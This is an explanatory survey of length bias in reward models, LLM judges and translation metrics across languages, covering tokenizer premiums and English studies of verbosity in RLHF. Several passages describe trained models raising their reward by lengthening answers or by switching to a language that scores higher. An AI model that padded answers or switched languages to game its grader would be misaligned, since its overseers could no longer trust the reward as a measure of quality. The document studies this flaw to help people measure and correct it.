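# Length bias in reward models and automated graders across languages

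## What length bias is and how automated graders score text

An automated grader has a length bias if its scores vary with a text's length when the quality stays the same. Automated graders are models that score text in place of a person. Developers use them to rank chatbots, filter out unsafe or poor answers, and pick the best of several translations. Graders also supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. A grader with a length bias can rank the wrong chatbot first, or train a model to write longer answers that are no better.

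Researchers have studied the biases of such graders mainly in English, as Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) note in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. But the same answer takes up a different amount of text in each language. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), answers to English prompts had 52% fewer words in Norwegian than in English, but only 25% fewer tokens, the pieces of words into which a model splits text. If a grader responds to length, these differences could raise or lower the scores of a whole language.

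### Three kinds of grader

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, called the scalar reward. For the question "How do I remove limescale from a kettle?" and an answer that recommends vinegar, it might return 2.3. The number has no unit and no fixed minimum or maximum, and it can only be interpreted by comparing it with other rewards from the same model. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into the reward, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

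A judge is a language model given written instructions to grade responses. It can give a pointwise score, which rates one response on its own, such as 4 out of 5 for the vinegar answer. It can also make a pairwise choice between two responses to the same prompt, such as picking the vinegar answer over one that recommends wire wool. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers that model's answer to a baseline's. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) calls judges "generative reward models", as do other papers.

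Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation against the source text alone, without a reference translation. If the German source gives a train's departure as eight o'clock and the English translation has nine, a QE metric should return a low score. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide these metrics into learned ones, which developers train on human ratings, and judges that list the errors in a translation. Both derive from Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for human annotators that deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, such as, probably, the wrong departure time, on a 25-point scale. The deductions add up over the whole text, so a long translation loses more points than a short one with the same rate of errors, and length can affect the score even before a model is trained.

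### From preferences to a scalar reward

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to give either of them a mark. Developers therefore train most reward models on triples: a prompt, the response that an annotator chose and the response that the annotator rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to numbers. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

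P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a 50% probability that the chosen answer is preferred over the rejected one, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). This term is 0.13 for a triple in which the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 for one in which it trails by two points.

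The formula doesn't include length, but a reward model can still learn to favor longer answers from the data. If annotators mostly chose the longer answers, a reward that rises with length lowers the loss, even if they chose those answers for other reasons.

Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this also holds when the constant varies from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Preference data therefore identify the true reward only up to such a shift, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity.

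For a reward model that covers several languages, a question in Hindi and the same question in English are two different prompts. If annotators compare answers only within the same language, the loss does not penalise the model for adding three points to every Hindi answer's score.

### A formal definition

Zhang and colleagues define length bias as ordinary statistical bias, taken at one length at a time:

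Bias(l) = E[predicted score at length l] − true quality

Here E is the average over all source and translation pairs of length l, and the true quality comes from human assessment. A positive value means that the grader overrates texts of that length, and a negative value means that it underrates them. Suppose that annotators give every translation in a set 90 out of 100, while a metric averages 92 on translations of 50 tokens and 85 on those of 250. Its bias is +2 at the shorter length and −5 at the longer, so it favours short text. A metric that averaged 92 at both lengths would overrate the translations, but it would have no length bias in the relevant sense, because its error would not change with length.

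The definition needs an adjustment for reward models. The zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, so there is no true value to subtract from a reward. Researchers can still measure the difference in average reward between long and short answers of equal quality.

Length bias can favour either longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models concise and verbose versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model scored the verbose versions higher, while several newer models scored them lower. The developers of those newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

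### Content and padding

A grader has a length bias if it gives answers extra points for padding. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. An answer that gives the proportion of vinegar to water, the waiting time and the number of rinses is longer than "use vinegar" and more useful, so a grader should score it higher. Praising the question at the start and repeating the advice at the end would also make an answer longer, but they wouldn't improve it and shouldn't raise its score.

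Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this distinction on a judge. They assume that judged quality is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure as conditional entropy and which grows with length. The November 2023 preview version of GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. The researchers altered the answers and recorded their win rate against the unaltered ones, where 50% means no preference. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost more often than they won. Detailed answers did better than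 the originals, and concise ones did worse.

So the judge did not reward length alone. But the test is coarse, because repeating a text three times is an obvious defect. A judge that penalizes it might still reward the milder padding that chatbots produce.

Deciding which answers are of equal quality is also harder than it looks in the kettle example. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them, so a score with no correlation to length may be the wrong goal. But padding wastes the reader's time, and a grader is arguably right to deduct something for it. Fein and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by choosing a narrower goal than general neutrality towards length. They ask only that verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one.

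Lamparth and colleagues call a feature of a response spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it when the prompt and all the other features under study are held fixed. Length may well not meet this definition, because it accompanies things that improve an answer, and preference data alone cannot fully settle whether it is spurious.

This is why a raw correlation between length and score is weak evidence of length bias. Suppose three answers about the kettle have 50, 100 and 150 words and contain one, two and three of the necessary steps, respectively. Grader A awards a point per step, and grader B awards a point per 50 words. Both give scores of 1, 2 and 3, which correlate perfectly with length. The graders differ on a padded answer that has 150 words but only one step, which A scores 1 and B scores 3.

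Longer answers still receive higher scores after careful statistical controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines judges on medical questions, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 0.59 in rubric score and 1.31 places in rank on one set of questions. The analysis compared answers to the same question under the same judge, and controlled for each answer's position and the model that wrote it. A generous judge or an unusually demanding question therefore cannot explain the result, but longer answers could still score higher because they are more complete.

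Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, built a test case in which they knew which part of the association between length and reward was misleading. They used the output of a film-review sentiment classifier as the reward, since its scores should depend little on length. Then they resampled the reviews to make a growing share of the long ones positive. The simple difference in average score between long and short reviews shifted strongly with the make-up of the sample, even though the classifier stayed the same.

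Their own estimate stayed near zero. To get it, they had a language model rewrite each text to the opposite length and then back again, and they compared the two rewrites. Incidental changes, such as corrected typos, then occur in both rewrites and cancel out. On actual reward models, the plain comparison also gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. The cancellation depends on the incidental changes being alike in both directions, which is a demanding assumption for length because a model has to add material to lengthen a text and cut material to shorten it.

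### Within one language and between languages

Evidence on length bias across languages has to answer two questions separately:

- Does a grader favour longer answers, or shorter ones, within one language when quality is equal?
- Does it score one language higher than another because texts in that language are longer?

To test for length bias within a language, an experiment changes the length of an answer and keeps the language the same. Testing for it between languages requires parallel items, which are the same prompts and responses translated into several languages. Even then, a gap in scores is not enough to show length bias, because something other than length may have caused it.

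Zhou and colleagues break scores across languages down into a sum of terms, one of which is the model's uncertainty about the text. With length in the place of uncertainty, the sum becomes

score = content + β × length + b(language) + noise

where β is the number of points that each extra token adds or removes, and b is a constant for each language that covers everything except length. Suppose that β is 0.01 and that an answer takes 100 tokens in English and 200 in language B, a token premium of 2 (the number of times more tokens that the same content needs than in English). Length then explains one point of the gap between the two versions. If the gap is three points, the other two belong to b.

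A grader can favor longer answers within each language without giving higher scores to languages that use more tokens, because it might judge length relative to what is normal for each language. The script or the amount of training data could also cause a gap in scores between languages, so a gap alone doesn't show a length bias. Trends within and between languages can even run in opposite directions. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that rewards for chat answers mostly fell as uncertainty rose within a language, but languages with higher average uncertainty received higher average rewards.

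### Why a constant can escape notice

Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points to every answer in language B, and a developer's filter passes any answer with a reward above zero.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward in English | Reward in language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | worse | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | better | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | worse | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The better answer wins for both prompts in both languages, by the same margins of 2.0 and 2.5 points, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities are also identical. However, the filter passes two of the four answers in English and three in language B, where the worse answer to prompt 1 also passes.

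Zhou and colleagues report a real case of this pattern. For the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", a reward model ranked a response that challenges the premise above one that accepts it, in both English and Ukrainian. The response that accepts the premise scored −4.51 in English, and the filter rejected it. Its Ukrainian counterpart scored +3.57 and passed the same threshold. Measured differences between languages vary somewhat from item to item, but their constant part behaves as in the table.

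The standard accuracy measure for reward models cannot detect a constant added to every score in a given language. Gureja and colleagues, whose benchmark covers 23 languages, count a reward model as right when it scores the chosen response above the rejected one for the same prompt, and the constant cancels out of that comparison. RLHF is partly protected for the same reason. Lamparth and colleagues note that a shift that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal trained model unchanged. But if the model being trained can answer a prompt in more than one language, it could earn a higher reward by switching languages, a risk that Zhou and colleagues raise.

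A length effect that operates through tokens, unlike a constant for the language, can change which answer wins, because the two answers in a pair usually differ in length. Suppose the better answer deserves a lead of 1.5 points, but the worse one is 100 tokens longer in English. At 0.01 points per token, the better answer still wins by 0.5. In language B, with its token premium of 2, the worse answer is 200 tokens longer and wins by 0.5. If the grader rewards tokens, it should therefore make more wrong choices in languages with a high token premium on pairs where the worse answer is longer, whereas a constant would not add any.

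## How answer length differs between languages

Answer lengths are hard to compare across languages because a text can be longer than its translation when measured in one unit and shorter in another.

### Units of length

The most familiar unit is the word, which programs usually define as anything between two spaces. Characters are letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces. Bytes measure the storage that characters occupy. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a Hindi, Khmer or Chinese character three. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, and most model families have their own tokenizer.

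The first three rows of the table give counts for the English sentence "The descaling instructions are in the user manual." and its translations into German ("Die Entkalkungsanleitung steht im Benutzerhandbuch.") and Chinese ("除垢说明在用户手册中。"). One sentence is a poor guide to token counts, so the last two rows give averages from a larger sample. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations through several tokenizers, including Mistral's and DeepSeek's.

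| Unit | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, split at spaces | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Characters | 50 | 51 | 11 |
| Bytes | 50 | 51 | 33 |
| Tokens in news text, Mistral (English = 100) | 100 | 129 | 140 |
| Tokens in news text, DeepSeek (English = 100) | 100 | 150 | 95 |

The German sentence has three fewer words than the English one but one more character. German news needs 29% or 50% more tokens than English news. Chinese has by far the fewest characters, but whether it has more tokens than English depends on the tokenizer.

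Words are the least comparable of these units. The German for "user manual" is a single word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to split the text into words before counting them. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) notes that a Chinese word holds close to one morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, while a Malayalam word can contain several that mark gender, tense and person. A 200-word limit therefore allows more content in Malayalam than in Chinese.

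### Why tokenizers split some languages into more pieces

Most language models use byte-level byte pair encoding, as Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* The method starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a training corpus into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. Common English words become single tokens because they appear often in the corpus. A rare Khmer word may never be merged, in which case it takes three tokens per character.

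Other languages probably need more tokens than English because developers train tokenizers mostly on English. Serval tested this by training tokenizers on a fixed amount of English and French text from the European Parliament and varying only the French share. With no French in the training data, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With 25% French the ratio was 1.17, and more French brought little further gain. The lowest ratio was 0.74, so changing the training mix alone can make French text about a quarter shorter in tokens than English, although this also split English into more pieces.

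The training mix explains only part of the difference in token counts between scripts. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on parallel text with one language per script, which held content and the amount of data constant. Differences remained at every vocabulary size from 5,000 to 50,000. Most scripts needed many more tokens when the vocabulary was small, but the Latin and Korean scripts were less affected.

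### Token premiums from 2023 to 2026

The token premium compares the two sides of a parallel corpus:

premium = tokens in all the translated sentences / tokens in all the English sentences

Petrov and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 and, according to Serval, found premiums of up to 15. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues ran part of FLORES-200 through ChatGPT's tokenizer. This corpus has human translations of 3,001 sentences into 200 languages, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens for the same content.

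Newer tokenizers have reduced some of these premiums, but very unevenly. Serval measured the following on the news corpus:

| Language | Mistral Tekken | Gemma 3 | OpenAI o200k | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
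| Hindi | 1.84 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 2.63 |
| Khmer | 14.32 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 8.50 |

Across 124 non-English translations, the median premium ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Serval's laboratory also presents its own French tokenizer, so it has an interest in the subject, but the paper checks its counts against the developers' own software. The corpus is all translated news, so chat answers with lists, code or slang could give different ratios.

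How much length bias favors a language depends on how many extra tokens the grader's tokenizer uses for it, whichever model wrote the answer. A 200-token English answer would take about 268 tokens in Hindi with Gemma 3's tokenizer and about 912 with Qwen3's. If graders added 0.01 points per token, the Hindi answer would gain 0.7 points over the English one from a grader with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 7.1 from a grader with Qwen3's. Comparing graders with different tokenizers could therefore test whether tokens cause a gap between two languages, because if they do, the gaps should differ greatly in size.

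Some papers instead report tokens per word, which works for comparing tokenizers on one language. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), Ukrainian news takes about 2.2 tokens per word with Llama 4 and 3.6 with Qwen3. Tokens per word is misleading for comparing languages, because the same content can take a different number of words in each. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives 1.44 tokens per French word and 1.22 per English word on OpenAI's o200k, a ratio of 1.18, while Serval's premium for the same content on the same tokenizer is 1.36. The two papers use different corpora, but the gap implies that the French translations have about 15% more words than the English originals. The other tokenizers that both papers cover imply nearly the same figure.

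### Three causes of a length difference

An answer can have more tokens in one language than in another because the tokenizer needs more tokens per character, because the language needs more characters for the same content, or because the model says more. These multiply:

token ratio = tokens per character (ratio) × characters per unit of content (ratio) × amount of content (ratio)

A parallel corpus has the same content in both languages, so the last ratio is 1 and the other two can be measured. Serval found that French news had 1.18 times as many characters as the English original. Mistral's tokenizer needed 1.11 times as many tokens per character for French as for English, and 1.18 × 1.11 gives the premium of 1.31. Llama 3's tokenizer needed 1.33 times as many. The extra characters in French therefore account for more of the premium than the tokenizer does with Mistral, but less with Llama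 3.

Serval describes this split as accounting rather than causal analysis. The factor of 1.18 is for translations, and a translator may spell out what a French journalist would leave implicit. This expansion adds length but no content, so a fair translation metric should ignore it.

The amount of content can also differ between languages when models write their own answers. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. Running the games in the median non-English language cost 31% more than in English. The games were the same in every language, but the models chose their own moves and wording, so the 31% combines the effects of all three causes.

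### English and Norwegian answers

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* comes closer to separating them. The researchers put 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life to five models. Each model answered each question once in each of four conditions, with the prompt in English or Norwegian and the answer in either language. After the researchers removed questions that a model had refused in any condition, 337 answers per condition remained, or 1,348 in all. Their mean lengths in words were:

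| | English answer | Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

When people wrote to a chatbot in the language they wanted the answer in, as most do, Norwegian answers were about 20% shorter than English ones in words but 31% longer in tokens (804.3 tokens against 614.1). Norwegian used 2.3 tokens per word and English 1.4. A grader that favoured long answers would therefore favour English if it responded to words and Norwegian if it responded to tokens. Correcting a score for length depends just as much on the unit used.

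The token figures come from a single tokenizer, OpenAI's older cl100k_base, not the five models' own tokenizers. *The African Language Tax* reports that OpenAI's newer o200k needs 16% fewer tokens per word than cl100k_base for French, but about the same number for English. If Norwegian improved as much as French, the 31% gap would shrink to about 11%.

Compound words explain little of the difference in answer length between Norwegian and English. Norwegian forms compounds as German does, which might make its words fewer but longer, yet for English prompts the Norwegian answers averaged 7.0 characters per word and the English ones 7.2.

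The models wrote less when the prompt and answer were in different languages. Norwegian answers were 41% shorter in words when the prompt was in English, and English answers were 37% shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian. These comparisons are the clearest evidence on how much the models said, because each is between answers in the same language, so neither the language nor the tokenizer can explain the difference. However, when the languages differed, the prompt also included an extra instruction, such as "answer in Norwegian", which may have caused some of the shortening.

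Models differed widely in how much they shortened their answers. The researchers report the shortening as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. A value of 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. The values below compare English and Norwegian answers to English prompts. The paper doesn't give values by model for the everyday case, where the prompt and answer are in the same language.

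| Model | Mean words, English answer | Mean words, Norwegian answer | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 542.5 | 157.1 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 440.9 | 175.3 | 3.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 661.3 | 345.8 | 2.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 170.9 | 126.2 | 1.52 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 324.0 | 213.5 | 0.78 |

A large d does not always mean a large gap in words. Claude's answers differed by 45 words and Phi-4's by 110, but Phi-4 has the lower d because its answers varied more in length.

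The paper suggests that training on English preference data may have made the models wordier in English, since raters tend to favour long English answers. Some of the length difference would then come from length bias in earlier training, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

In the everyday comparison, most of the models had a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens per answer, and 110 answers stopped without closing punctuation. Of these, 58 were Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts, about one in six of all such answers. The Norwegian answers would have been longer without the limit, so the true gap is probably smaller than 20% in words and larger than 31% in tokens.

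The researchers also did not measure whether the everyday answers contained the same amount of content. They compared answers with LaBSE, a model that turns text in many languages into vectors, and found a mean similarity of about 0.83 across the four conditions. They take this as a sign that the meaning was preserved, but a full answer and a thin one on the same subject can also have similar vectors. Translating the Norwegian answers into English and measuring their length again would give a better idea of how much less content they contain. The study also covers only one pair of languages, both written in the Latin script.

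### Claude in six European languages

Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six languages and ran each prompt three times in each language, for a total of 216 answers, or 36 per language.

| Language | Mean words | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 266.4 | +25% |
| Spanish | 239.5 | +12% |
| Italian | 239.0 | +12% |
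| Romanian | 219.8 | +3% |
| English | 213.4 | 0% |
| German | 204.9 | −4% |

French answers had 25% more words than English ones and 30% more than German ones. Baluta raises the possibility that French speakers receive more information, but word counts cannot establish this. If French translations have about 15% more words than their English originals, as the token figures imply, that difference could account for more than half of the gap between French and English. Compounds lower the German word count, so the 30% gap probably overstates the difference in content even more.

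Some of the difference in length comes from what Claude chose to say. One prompt was "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" In all three German runs, Claude asked for more details before giving any guidance. In French, it went on to give reflective advice, which is longer than a request for details in any language.

Counting words removes the tokenizer from the comparison, but the study's design doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of content. Each mean also rests on only 12 prompts, because three runs of the same prompt are not three independent questions. One or two unusually long sets of answers could therefore change the order of the languages, and the paper reports no standard deviations.

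### Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau

Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, tested whether models respond safely to harmful or sensitive prompts in Indonesia. They used 500 parallel prompts in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three local languages, and reported the mean length of the answers in characters. The models below are those that answered in at least one local language:

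| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Minangkabau | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 743 | 679 | 674 | 610 | 669 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 747 | 768 | 669 | 662 | 669 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 1,118 | 1,019 | – | 1,006 | 1,036 |
| Sailor2 | 2,154 | 1,999 | – | 1,796 | 1,800 |
| SeaLLMs v3 | 337 | 298 | – | 299 | – |
| SahabatAI | 529 | 460 | – | 441 | 605 |

All six models wrote 10% to 18% fewer characters in Javanese than in formal Indonesian. Javanese may be more compact, or the models may include less content in their Javanese answers. The tokenizer can't explain the difference because the lengths are in characters, not tokens, but character counts alone can't show which of the two explanations is right.

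Four models wrote shorter answers in Sundanese than in formal Indonesian, while SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, wrote answers that were 14% longer in Sundanese. A property of the language should shift length in the same direction for every model, so at least part of the difference must come from the content of the answers. Length also varied far more between models than between languages. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2's answers were more than six times as long as those of SeaLLMs.

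There are more prompts than in the Norwegian and Claude studies, but they cover a narrow range. A model can refuse a harmful request in a sentence or two, so a language in which it refuses more often will have a shorter average even if its other answers are just as long. There are no English answers for comparison, no counts in words or tokens, and no measure of spread. GPT-4o also replied to many of the Minangkabau prompts in Indonesian, so the Minangkabau average of 674 characters includes answers in both languages.

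## English-language tests of length bias in reward models and judges

Length differences between languages can distort scores only if graders respond to length. Researchers have mostly tested this in English, either by measuring how scores vary with length or by lengthening answers on purpose.

### A reward based only on length

Early RLHF researchers noticed that models wrote longer answers after training, but largely dismissed this as an artefact of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open questions. In Stack, the answers come from a technical forum, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was prompted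 to make one worse, for example with an instruction to be unhelpful.

The researchers first ran ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained on each dataset. Then they repeated the training with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Regardless of content, a WebGPT answer of 156 tokens therefore received the full reward of 1, and one of 78 tokens received 0.5.

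A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with answers from the starting model, before reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates against the starting model, where 50% means no improvement. It covers 500 prompts per dataset and shows the mean answer length in brackets.

| Answers from | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100 tokens) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
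| RLHF with a learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned rewards on all three datasets, even though those were trained on thousands of preference labels.

The researchers acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this cannot explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the starting model were longer than those from length-only training, yet they won less often. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways. The researchers suspect that the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description.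 When they removed the penalty, answers grew to over 160 tokens on both datasets, but win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

Singhal and colleagues also checked whether rewards rose for answers of similar length. They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each group before and after ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in reward came from improvements within groups, and the rest came from a shift to longer answers. Improvements within groups accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

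The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a version with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept answers to about 120 tokens, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

### From preference labels to longer answers

The bias begins in the preference labels. In Singhal and colleagues' data, the longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. These imbalances are modest, and some may be justified, since a longer answer can be more informative.

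The reward models turned this modest imbalance into a strong one. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. To find out why, the researchers tracked the gap in reward between the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests that the models had trouble learning what made one answer better. The pairs they ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones in which the longer answer was preferred. In most of their confident errors, they scored the longer answer higher although the label favored the shorter one.

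Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn a higher reward, which it can easily do by writing more. The researchers tried several changes to this last stage, including penalizing length and removing very long answers from training. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward. In the others, answers were usually shorter than after ordinary RLHF but still longer than the starting model's. This suggests that the reward model is the main source of the increase in length.

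Balancing the preference data had a larger effect, though not on every dataset. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The chatbot trained with that reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat the ordinary RLHF version in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, so unequal numbers of long and short winners cannot be the only cause of the length bias.

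Developers can also use judges instead of people to label preferences, which is cheaper but may add the judge's own length bias. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always preferred it. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers then compared GPT-4's choices with human choices between pairs of chatbot conversations.

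People also leaned towards the longer answers. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them when they did, but it often chose the longer answer even when they had preferred the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measure this as a difference between two error rates:

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer answer)

A judge scores 0 if it disagrees with people equally often in both cases, and a positive score means it favors length more than people do. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

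This measure treats the human choice as correct, which can make an unbiased judge look biased. For example, if the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and people identify the better answer 80% of the time, they will choose the longer answer in 56 pairs, 8 of them wrongly, and the shorter one in 44 pairs, 12 of them wrongly. A judge that always picks the better answer then disagrees with people in 14% of the first group and 27% of the second. The difference gives it a score of 0.13, even though it has no length bias. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 could have the same cause. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is more informative, provided that both judges saw the same pairs.

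Scoring answers against a checklist that mostly rewards the presence of content can push a model towards longer answers, even without preference labels. Lamparth and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found similar growth in answer length when the reward came from such a checklist. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but not more of those that require something to be absent.

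### Correlations between length and reward

Fein and colleagues looked for the same correlation in four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They used these five models, which they had also used in their mathematics test, to score the answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs good answers with worse ones on safety, reasoning and chat. The first column of figures below gives the Spearman correlation between length and reward over all these answers. It compares rank orders, so it equals 1 if every longer answer receives a higher reward. The values are uncorrected, meaning that the researchers had not yet applied their probe for removing the link to length.

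The next two columns show the share of questions in the mathematics test on which the model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184.

| Reward model | Correlation on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
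| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.369 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.267 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

All five correlations are positive, but only DeBERTa did better in the mathematics test when the correct answer was verbose. The AllenAI model has a higher correlation than Skywork Llama (0.369 against 0.267), yet its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the correct answer became longer, compared with 7.5 points for Skywork Llama. The correlation predicted neither the direction nor the size of verbosity's effect on accuracy. However, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions and may have introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, which a reward model could rightly penalise.

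The correlations can mislead because they combine answers to different prompts. For example, answers to a prompt asking for the capital of Peru might be short and earn rewards around 1, while answers to a prompt asking for a week's itinerary there might be long and earn around 4. Length and reward would then correlate strongly over the whole set, even if the reward model ignored length when comparing two itineraries. The gap in rewards may not reflect quality either, because the zero point of a reward can differ between prompts and between languages.

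Fein and colleagues collected 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. With the answers to all prompts pooled, the absolute correlation averaged 0.32 across the five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, it averaged 0.10. DeBERTa had the highest within-prompt correlation, at 0.17, and the AllenAI model's was −0.06. The within-prompt correlation is therefore the relevant one for a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

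Even among answers to the same prompt, the longer ones may be better. In RewardBench 2, a perfectly accurate reward model's scores would correlate positively with length if the good answers were longer than the bad ones.

A real preference for length can also leave a benchmark result almost unchanged. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined how five reward models chose between pairs of short scenarios in a task on utilitarian ethics. It fitted the model

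log-odds of choosing the first candidate = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in tokens)

where β₀ gives the expected choice when both candidates are equally long. All five models preferred the longer candidate, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. At those values, ten extra tokens would turn an even choice into a 67% to 80% chance of picking the longer scenario. But accuracy at equal length differed from the raw accuracy by at most three percentage points. The two scenarios in a pair had nearly the same average length, 14.4 and 14.7 words, so the preference for length probably helped the correct candidate about as often as it hurt it. On a benchmark whose correct answers were systematically shorter, the same preference could do much more damage.

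### Padded and truncated answers

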